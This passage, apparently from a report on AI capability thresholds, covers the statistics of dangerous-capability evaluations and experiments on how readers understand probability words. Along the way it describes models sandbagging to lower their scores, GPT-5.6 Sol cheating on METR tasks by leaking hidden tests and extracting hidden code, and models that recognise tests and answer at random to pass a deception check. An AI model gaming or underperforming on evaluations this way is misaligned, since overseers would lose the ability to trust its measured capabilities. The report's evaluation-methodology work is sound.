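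Reports should explain why a result is undecided. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way of auditing AI research agents, attributes each "inconclusive" verdict to either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) proposes giving each hypothesis its own verdict of pass, fail or not estimable. For its main safety claim, it requires the upper 95% limit on the rate of wrongly accepted components, not just the observed rate, to be at most 20%. It describes the 20% as a tolerance for one experiment, not a universal standard.

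GPT-6 Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78%) on research bugs, below OpenAI's cut-off for High in AI self-improvement. If the bugs were independent draws from a larger pool of similar ones, the 95% interval would run from about 62% to 89%. Unless the cut-off was above 89%, this result alone would not establish that the model's true success rate on such bugs is below it.

### The same result with different priors

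To estimate the probability that a capability is absent, a reviewer has to combine the test result with a prior, meaning how likely she thought the capability was before she saw the result. A 95% confidence level therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the capability is absent.

Suppose a result is four times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present. A reviewer who began with even odds now has odds of 1 to 4 that the capability is present, a probability of 20%. A colleague who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, ends at 1 to 16, or about 6%. Neither has made a mistake, but after reading the same report, the first reviewer thinks the capability is more than three times as likely to be present as the second does.

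The factor of four also depends on what "absent" means. Compared with a model that succeeds 1% of the time, a model that can't do the task at all is four times more likely to fail 138 times in a row, but a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time is only twice as likely. A reviewer who would accept 0.5% as safe should therefore draw a weaker conclusion from those failures than one who compares the dangerous rate with zero.

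Even the 299 failures needed for 95% confidence may not persuade someone who already strongly believed the model had the capability. A model that can't do the task is about 20 times more likely to produce that result than one with a 1% success rate. A reviewer who was 90% sure beforehand that the capability was present would still give it a 31% probability.

Priors can rest on good evidence. Greenblatt was confident that Claude Opus 4.5 was below Anthropic's threshold partly because he assumed it was not a big jump from earlier models. A reviewer who expected a big jump could have read the same system card and remained worried. Kaur wants evaluators to report how much more likely the result is under one hypothesis than under the other, so each reader can combine that figure with their own prior.

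### The same probability with different costs

Reviewers who agree on the probability, P, may still disagree about what to do. Applying safeguards is a false alarm if the capability is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C_false alarm. Doing nothing is a miss if the capability is present, so its expected cost is P × C_miss. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

P > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

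A reader who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should want safeguards when the probability that the capability is present is above 10%, while one who thinks they are equally bad should want them only above 50%. At 30%, the first reader should want safeguards and the second should not. The table applies both rules to the result that was four times as likely if the capability was absent as if it was present.

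| Prior | Probability after the test | Miss nine times as bad | Miss and false alarm equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | Act | Do not act |
| 20% | 6% | Do not act | Do not act |

The difference in priors matters only to readers who give heavy weight to missing a danger. When readers disagree about a threshold conclusion, it would therefore help to ask them for a probability as well as a verdict. A developer may bear much of the loss from an unnecessary delay, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger, so an outside reviewer may reasonably want stronger evidence that the danger is absent than the company does.

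Kaur uses the same reasoning to work out how long a test must be. A regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should ask for a result that is at least 100 times more likely from an acceptable model than from a dangerous one. If a harmful output rate of 1% is dangerous and half that rate is acceptable, this takes 915 trials with no harmful outputs. For a dangerous rate of 0.1% it takes 9,204, and for one in 100,000 it takes more than 900,000. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as a practical limit, so the regulator would need other evidence for the rarest harms.

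### What the calculation leaves out

Weak elicitation can make a precise result misleading. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on CyberSecEval 2 with its original software and 71% with better software. More attempts with the original software would only have narrowed the interval around 5%.

Evaluators can check their elicitation with a positive control, a model they know has the capability. Kaur gives the example of a team whose test is positive 90% of the time if a model has the dangerous behaviour and 10% of the time if the model is acceptable. A negative result is then nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. If the test were also positive for 85% of acceptable models, a negative result would be only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model. A team that adapts its prompts has conducted one trial, even if it sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the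 previous answers.

A model that deliberately underperforms would lower its results in every trial, so running more trials would not reveal its full ability. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes restricting claims according to how much a model's behaviour may differ between testing and real use. The invented developer's model scored 62%, 13 points below the 75% cut-off. If it would score more than 13 points higher in real use, the developer would have to withdraw its claim that the model falls below the cut-off. If the difference is unknown, the claim is undetermined, and the developer would have to state what evidence could settle it. A difference that large is possible, since GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell by 16 points when OpenAI told it to do badly.

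UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants developers who claim that a model lacks a capability to give evidence that they guarded against both underperformance and weak elicitation. It also argues for less confidence in such claims as scores approach the threshold. At that point, a small hidden gap between measured and actual capability would be enough to reverse the conclusion.

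All the limits above assume independent trials, but test prompts often come in families of similar questions. If 299 prompts form groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 157 independent prompts. With no successes, the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur recommends this correction only as an approximation and prefers a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

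Repeated answers to the same prompt create a similar problem because they aren't independent. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. On one of the four, the model gave such a response in about half of its sampled answers. The results could therefore be treated as 328 trials, but not as 1,640. Anthropic also didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

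An average score can also hide a task that a model solves every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the American standards agency, distinguishes models that fail on the same tasks each time from those that fail unpredictably. A model that always solves the same one task in ten and a model that solves every task a tenth of the time both score 10%, but the first is reliable for an attacker who needs that one task. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by running each task several times, as the Princeton researchers did in their study.

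Random sampling can't exclude rare exceptions either. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, another ICML paper, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that a limited number of black-box tests can't, in general, certify how a model behaves across a whole family of tasks, because all the exceptions may be among the untested tasks. Evaluators can estimate the model's average performance on tasks drawn at random from a fixed pool, but a claim that it can never do something dangerous is about every task in the pool.

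Real attacks may not resemble the tasks in that pool. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, compares a consistent but inaccurate test to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Taking more readings would not correct the error. In an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), evaluators give a model a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen because they can't watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon. They could ask enough questions to estimate the model's score to within one percentage point and still not know how much harder or easier the real work would be.

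## Human baselines, time horizons and uplift as numerical anchors

A test score alone doesn't show how close a model is to causing harm, so developers compare it with something more familiar, such as how experts score, how long the work takes a person, or how many more beginners succeed with a model's help. Each comparison gives a number that can serve as a cut-off. Before relying on that number, a reviewer needs to know what it measures, whether another reviewer would calculate the same value, and how far it is from real-world harm.

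### Human baselines

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications to Google's chart. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A reviewer who rules out a capability when a model scores below expert level would have had no clear grounds to do so on any of the six tests.

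The comparison on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work, was uneven. The experts had to identify every correct answer to a question, while Gemini only had to pick one. OpenAI also used the single-answer format for o3. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended the harder format and used it to test o3 and an older OpenAI model, o1.

| Format | o1 | o3 |
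|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's test) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify every correct answer (SecureBio's test) | 35% | 44% |

In the easier, single-answer format, o3 looks no more capable than o1 in virology, possibly because both models were as close to the maximum as that format allows. In the harder format, o3 is nine points ahead. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Both models would be above a 50% cut-off in the easier format and below it in the harder one.

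Anthropic uses the experts' average on this test, 22.1%, as its cut-off for what it calls notable performance. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 59%, more than twice that average. Anthropic still wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model had reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, and as a precaution it treated Opus 5 as having reached it. Experts who miss most of these questions can still do virology, so the test leaves out much of what makes them experts.

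When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its cut-off for virology troubleshooting was 31%, also based on experts' scores. Readers can't tell from the two figures whether the companies used different questions or different experts.

The choice of experts is clearer in a test that Anthropic runs with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Models must predict how RNA sequences will perform and then design better ones. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set one cut-off at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the top score, and it compares a model's average over eight attempts with each. Opus 5 passed the lower cut-off. On another measure, which had no cut-off, one of the model's eight attempts beat the best person. A reviewer who thinks an attacker would keep trying and use the best result might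 give more weight to that attempt than to the average.

Even a well-chosen baseline applies only to the task tested. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic then had the models plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to rank the models reliably, but Anthropic used this evidence to conclude that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 at developing new weapons. The test scores alone would not have supported that conclusion.

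### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR gives models software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people need for them. It then fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a ten-hour horizon might need only minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours.

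A 50% success rate is convenient to measure but may not be the right level for a danger threshold. A company that wants to replace a researcher needs much better reliability, while an attacker who can try repeatedly may need less. If b were 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of two and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about six minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

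The tasks are also tidier than real work, since a program can usually score them. In follow-up research, METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged the overall quality of their work.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

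The last column of the table applies an invented cut-off of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| How METR scores cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not crossed |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Undecided |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Crossed, on the estimate alone |

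Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model didn't do the work, but it may underestimate a model that could have done it honestly. Leaving those attempts out avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so the interval runs from less than two days' work to more than five years'. Counting cheating as success gives an upper limit on how many tasks the model could have solved honestly. OpenAI took a similar approach when it counted Astra's refusals as correct answers. A reviewer who wants to rule out a capability would use that upper limit, but here it is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

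METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure might think METR had based its conclusion on that. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this figure would put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a ranking that holds only if every cheating attempt counts as a failure.

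A time horizon estimate can support a conclusion when even the top of its range is far below a dangerous level. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom. Even so, two reviewers could disagree about where in the range the model falls and still agree that it couldn't do weeks of research alone. METR used the estimate to support its view that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

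### Uplift and the novice laboratory trial

Uplift relates more directly to real harm because it measures what people achieve with a model. Evaluators usually express it as a risk ratio, which is the success rate of people with a model divided by the success rate of people without one. A ratio of 2 means people with the model succeed twice as often.

The laboratory trial mentioned earlier is the largest public one of its kind. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type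 of virus that doesn't cause disease. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to choose. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling.

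The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates it observed, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI provided any benefit.

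| Cut-off for a typical task | Reading of the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 |
|---|---|
| Any increase (ratio above 1) | Undecided |
| Half as many successes again (1.5) | Undecided |
| Twice as many (2) | Undecided |
| Three times as many (3) | Not crossed |

Reviewers whose cut-off for action is any increase, a 50% increase or a doubling could all accept this analysis, but none of them could tell from it whether the models had passed their cut-off. Only reviewers whose cut-off is a ratio above 2.62 could tell.

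Any reviewer who followed the registered plan would calculate 0.79. The 1.42 figure depends on choices the team made later, when it knew how few people had finished. The team tried several statistical models, which broadly agreed on the average effect but gave different results for individual tasks. A reader who trusts only registered analyses would see no sign of uplift, while one who accepts the later analysis would see a probable but modest benefit.

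The same result can look larger or smaller depending on which ratio is reported. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The risk ratio, which divides the success rates, is 1.25, while the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success, is about 1.8. The odds ratio is the one to compare with the study that found 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol, because that figure is also an odds ratio.

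The practical effect of an uplift ratio depends on how many people succeed without help. A ratio of 1.42 would raise a success rate of 6.6% by about 3 percentage points and a success rate of 55.3% by about 23 points. The ratio also depends on the comparison. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 10% with last year's model and 20% with this year's. The new model's uplift is fourfold compared with the internet and twofold compared with its predecessor. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021, shows the cumulative increase that comparisons with each previous model can miss.

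Completion rates may also miss help that matters. People with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. With more time, some might have finished. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong advice about which DNA sequences and materials to use.

Unlike someone making a weapon, the trial's participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into a complete project. Their success rates may therefore overstate what a novice could do alone. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, and novices with more practice might get more help from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

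### Twofold research acceleration

For AI research, the harm is harder to picture, and Anthropic measures the pace of progress instead. Its threshold has two parts, as Anthropic explains in its report on Claude Opus 5. A model crosses it by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress, for which Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling caused by AI itself:

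speed-up = pace of progress with AI's help / pace of progress without it

Reviewers have to estimate the denominator, the pace of progress without AI, which nobody can observe because Anthropic has no second research department that works without Claude. Progress could also double because the company bought more chips or hired more people, rather than because of AI.

In the Opus 5 report, Anthropic relies on three kinds of evidence:

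- Its own capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The company looks for a steeper rise over time. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Both are above the earlier trend, but Anthropic saw no sign that progress had sped up again since Mythos Preview.
- Internal measures of acceleration, which combine estimates of productivity with data on how much staff use AI and how much of the research output it assists. These showed a "meaningful acceleration" short of a doubling, and no jump when Opus 5 arrived.
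- Daily use of the model by staff, who didn't find it close to replacing them. This bears on the first part of the threshold, and Anthropic gives it the most weight.

Anthropic no longer counts the automated research tasks it began to retire with Opus 4.6. Opus 5 beat the highest human cut-off on all but two of them.

The capability index can't separate AI's contribution from that of more computing power, because a benchmark score is the same whatever caused the improvement. Outsiders also can't reproduce the index, because Anthropic builds it partly from internal results and recalculates it whenever it adds models. The internal measures are more closely related to the threshold, but Anthropic publishes only some of them, for competitive reasons. The August risk report and the September Opus 5.5 report also considered how fast the company's research was moving.

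Anthropic found that AI mostly speeds up engineering work, with less effect on research judgement. That makes the overall figure sensitive to how much of the work is engineering. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI makes engineering ten times as fast. If engineering is 50% of the work, research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast, which does not cross the threshold. If it is 60%, research goes 2.2 times as fast, which does. Two reviewers could therefore agree on everything they saw AI do and still reach opposite verdicts because their estimates of engineering's share differ by ten percentage points. The formula is a simplification, since people can do some tasks in parallel and may take on extra work when it takes less time, but a more realistic model would need more assumptions.

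### Proposed limits on risk

Some researchers want numerical limits that apply to every developer. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, propose several for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would consider a model an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it did one of the following:

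- It raised an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raised the accuracy, completeness or similar quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It took non-experts at least halfway to expert level, provided that this was an improvement of at least 10 points.

These limits are meant to leave a margin of safety. Anthropic once set its red line at a model that brought a non-expert up to expert level, which Raman and colleagues thought was too late. They also didn't want to call every measurable effect intolerable, because developers might then stop looking for small ones.

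The same test score can meet one limit but not another. In the invented example from earlier sections, biology undergraduates average 35% on the written questions and experts average 50%. Halfway between them is 42.5%, but that is an improvement of only 7.5 points, so undergraduates with the model would have to reach 45% to meet the third limit. A reviewer who treated the score as a measure of accuracy would apply the second limit, which requires 60%, well above the experts' average.

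A limit of 25 percentage points is lenient when few people succeed without help. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% in the share of novices who could complete the core tasks. That rise would more than double the share, but at 21.6 points it would still fall below the limit.

One objection to such limits is that a precise number can hide weak measurement. Raman and colleagues concede much of this. They cite an estimate that laboratory accidents could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, which other researchers heavily contested because it depended on so many assumptions. If a regulator set the limit at one such pandemic every 1,000 years, that estimate could not show whether the risk was above or below it. Partly for this reason, they base many of their limits on what a model can do. Gekker and colleagues also prefer capability thresholds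 to risk thresholds. They want a threshold to be convenient to measure and closely tied to the threat.

A capability limit is easier to check, but the number still needs a justification. Raman and colleagues call their recommendation of 25 points provisional. The figure roughly matches an earlier warning level of Anthropic's, and they don't derive it from an estimate of how many more attacks would succeed.

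Raman and colleagues propose a limit for deception that is easy to calculate but can miss a dangerous model. They suggest treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. Guessing would give 50%. But they point out that a model that recognised tests could answer these questions at random and keep scoring about 50%. Two evaluators could then agree on the score without learning anything about the danger.

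They argue for setting limits anyway because developers and governments have to act before the evidence is complete, so "good, not perfect" thresholds are better than none. They want limits specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would agree on the result. That also requires a rule for uncertainty, and they let evaluators choose whether to compare the limit with the average uplift or with the upper end of its confidence interval.

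Whether an evaluator used the average or the upper end of the interval would have mattered in the novice trial. If growing cells counts as a stage of an attack, the models raised success at that stage by 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 28. The average is below the 25-point limit, but the upper end is above it, so an evaluator using the upper end could not report that the models were below the limit. Raman and colleagues would have that evaluator run a larger study.

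## Experiments on how readers understand words and numbers

Researchers have seldom tested how people read evidence about AI risk, and when they have, they have mostly asked whether readers find a format clear. No published experiment seems to have varied the wording of a model report's conclusion while keeping the evidence the same. Psychologists have run such experiments on climate reports and intelligence assessments, which also have to express uncertain conclusions in a few words.

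### Readers of AI risk evidence

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website that grades 18 models on four risks from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each model gets a letter grade and a score out of 100, where higher means safer. Readers can see the benchmarks behind each grade and change how the site calculates it.

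The settings make a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72. If a reader chooses the worst-case view, which counts only a model's worst response to each test item, they score 36 and 50. Another control determines how much a model's general ability lowers its score:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight the reader gives to capability. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 50, and a less capable model has 60 and 20. With no weight on capability, the first model leads by 80 to 60. With a weight of one half, it trails by 63 to 69. Two readers who choose different weights on the same site could therefore rank the models in opposite orders.

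In the user study, 21 volunteers explored the site freely and then rated their agreement with 13 statements on a five-point scale. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score represents, and 14 for understanding how the choice between average and worst case could change the interpretation of a ranking. Only 10 gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score does not represent, the lowest result.

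Nobody asked the volunteers to judge a model, so the study can't show whether they would have reached the same verdict. It also measured only how well people thought they understood the site. The low score on the limits of the evidence matters for anyone judging a capability threshold, because the grade for weapons depends on how models respond to dangerous requests. The site also shows results from a quiz on weapons knowledge, but these don't count towards the grade, so a model could earn a good grade by refusing to share what it knows.

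*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a larger study, with 235 responses from AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. It compared a short, illustrated card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a report. Developers gave the card 67 on a standard usability scale and the report 59, though some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. Participants also chose whether to recommend or reject the system, and the researchers took these choices into account when comparing the quality of people's work. The card's higher usability score doesn't mean its readers were more likely to make the same choice.

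### One word, many probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed scale of probability terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the terms this way. The study showed 223 students and others at the University of Illinois 13 sentences adapted from the panel's 2007 report.

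One group saw only the sentences. A second could click a button to open the panel's scale. A third saw the panel's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range. For each sentence, people gave their best estimate of the probability it was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values they thought possible.

Without numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the panel's upper limit. The median for "very likely" was 86%, and a quarter of people put it below 70%. People tended to interpret extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale, so both warnings and reassurances sounded weaker than intended. When the text included numerical ranges, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, and the share of best estimates outside the panel's range fell from 53% to 41%.

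Budescu's team later repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages. Putting numerical ranges in the text again brought readings closer to the scale, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, reports that the vast majority of people took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Only a small minority read the term correctly without numbers, and adding them doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

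### Scales that disagree with each other

Part of the confusion arises because organisations give the same words different meanings. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that the American and British intelligence scales of the time differed on every phrase. The table adds the climate panel's scale and the one NATO adopted in 2016.

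| Phrase | Climate panel | NATO | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 10–40% | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 60–90% | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Very likely (NATO: highly likely) | Above 90% | Above 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% |

An American analyst would have called a 30% chance of an attack "unlikely", while a British colleague would have called it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming. The British scale had no phrase for a 12% chance. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that even scales with a common origin differ: the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted the climate panel's scale but ends "likely" at 90%, while the panel's range runs to 100%.

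Ho and colleagues tried to build better scales from how people already use the words. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched each of eight phrases. They compared the ratings with those of 27 British analysts. For the climate terms, they derived ranges from the answers of more than 300 Americans and tested them on British and Australian readers. Between 41% and 50% of those readers' best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the panel's official ranges.

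The new ranges for "very likely" start at 65% or 75% instead of 90%, so readers' estimates are more likely to fall within them, but they are less useful to an author who means 95%. A developer that wanted to report a very small chance of danger would have the same problem, because the new "very unlikely" covers everything up to 15%.

### A separate key or a range beside the word

Most organisations that use such a scale print it once, in a table, and expect readers to look it up. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether readers do. The study randomly assigned 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, to read eight statements from American intelligence reports in one of four formats.

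The main measure was how closely a reader's range matched the official one. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the key | 39% | 64% |
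| Words, with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people who had a link to the key opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. Even among them, the average overlap was only 44%. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues in which readers clicked on a link to the key one time in eight. EFSA reviewed this research, and its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* similarly reports that researchers agree in criticising the use of words alone and that a conversion table makes readings only slightly more consistent.

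The overlap measure somewhat unfairly penalises readers who interpret a phrase more narrowly than its official range. Someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45–55% is inside an official range of 40–60% but scores 50%. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analysed the data with a measure that removes this penalty. Agreement rose in every group, but the advantage of brackets remained.

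Authors may not need a probability word if they give its numerical range. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, who read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability either that half of them would survive or that half would die. It expressed that probability as "likely" or "unlikely", as the word with its NATO range, or as the range alone. Among people who had seen the full NATO scale beforehand, 40% of best estimates fell inside the correct range when the forecast used only the word, compared with 69% when it gave the range, with or without the word.

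People who saw only words gave nearly the same median for "likely" as for "unlikely", about 50%. More than a third answered between 49% and 51%, compared with fewer than a tenth of those who saw numbers. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people don't translate probability words into numbers at all. The word "half" in the forecast may also have suggested 50% to people who saw no other number. Ranges still did better when the researchers left out the answers near 50%.

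Readers in these experiments can score well by repeating what they are shown. A reader who sees "likely (60–90%)" and answers 75% may have thought about the forecast or just copied the middle of the range. Better scores therefore show that authors can get their estimate across, which words alone often fail to do, but not that readers will make better or more similar decisions.

### Direction and severity

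Probability words also imply a recommendation. "There is some possibility that the treatment works" draws attention to success, while "it is quite uncertain that the treatment works" draws attention to failure. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when it was described in the first way as in the second, even though a control group gave the two phrases the same probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse.

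None of these experiments tested "cannot rule out", which is missing from all four scales in the table above. The phrase literally fits any probability above zero. But by analogy with the treatment study, it probably makes readers focus on the chance that the model is dangerous, while "unlikely to have crossed the threshold" makes them focus on the chance that it is safe. A developer that estimated a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold could truthfully use either phrase, which is one reason to report the percentage as well.

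Readers also seem to disagree more about the meaning of negative phrases such as "unlikely". In the Wintle experiment, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 21 percentage points, compared with about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This should concern developers, because a reassuring conclusion is usually a claim that something is unlikely.

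The severity of an outcome can also change how people read a probability word. Budescu and colleagues and Wintle and colleagues both cite earlier studies that found this effect, for example when the same word described the chance of infection and the chance of death. Mandel and Irwin found no such effect from framing the outcome as half the civilians surviving rather than half dying. But both versions described the same number of deaths, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to harms of different sizes. Severity could still matter for a threshold that involves mass casualties.

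### The costs of numbers

Authors who prefer words often worry that a number would look more exact than their judgement is. Wintle and colleagues quote the objection that numbers give an "illusion of rigor". The climate panel chose words partly because its scientists disagreed, and a loose term let them agree on the same sentence.

The Illinois experiment gives some support to this worry. When the range beside "very likely" was 5 percentage points wide, people's own ranges for the term averaged 11 points. With the panel's wider range, the average was 23. Readers adjusted their uncertainty to the printed range, which is useful if a narrow range is justified but otherwise makes them more confident than the evidence allows. A developer that writes "3–5%" based on one small study would probably convince many people that it knows the answer to within two points.

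A wider range is the obvious remedy, and one Canadian intelligence unit's experience suggests that organisations can get used to publishing numbers. Wintle and colleagues report that from 2004 to 2011 the unit put scores out of ten beside its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff objected at first because the scores might look like scientific measurements. According to the manager who ran the trial, they got used to the numbers, which also drew more attention to the analysts' judgements and made their uncertainty easier to see.

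Numbers can also make an author less credible. Collins and Mandel found that forecasters who gave a low probability as a number were seen as more credible than those who used words if the forecast turned out wrong, but less credible if it turned out right. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 10% might therefore get less credit for being right than one that writes "unlikely", even though the number gives readers a clearer idea of the risk.

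### Applying the findings to threshold conclusions

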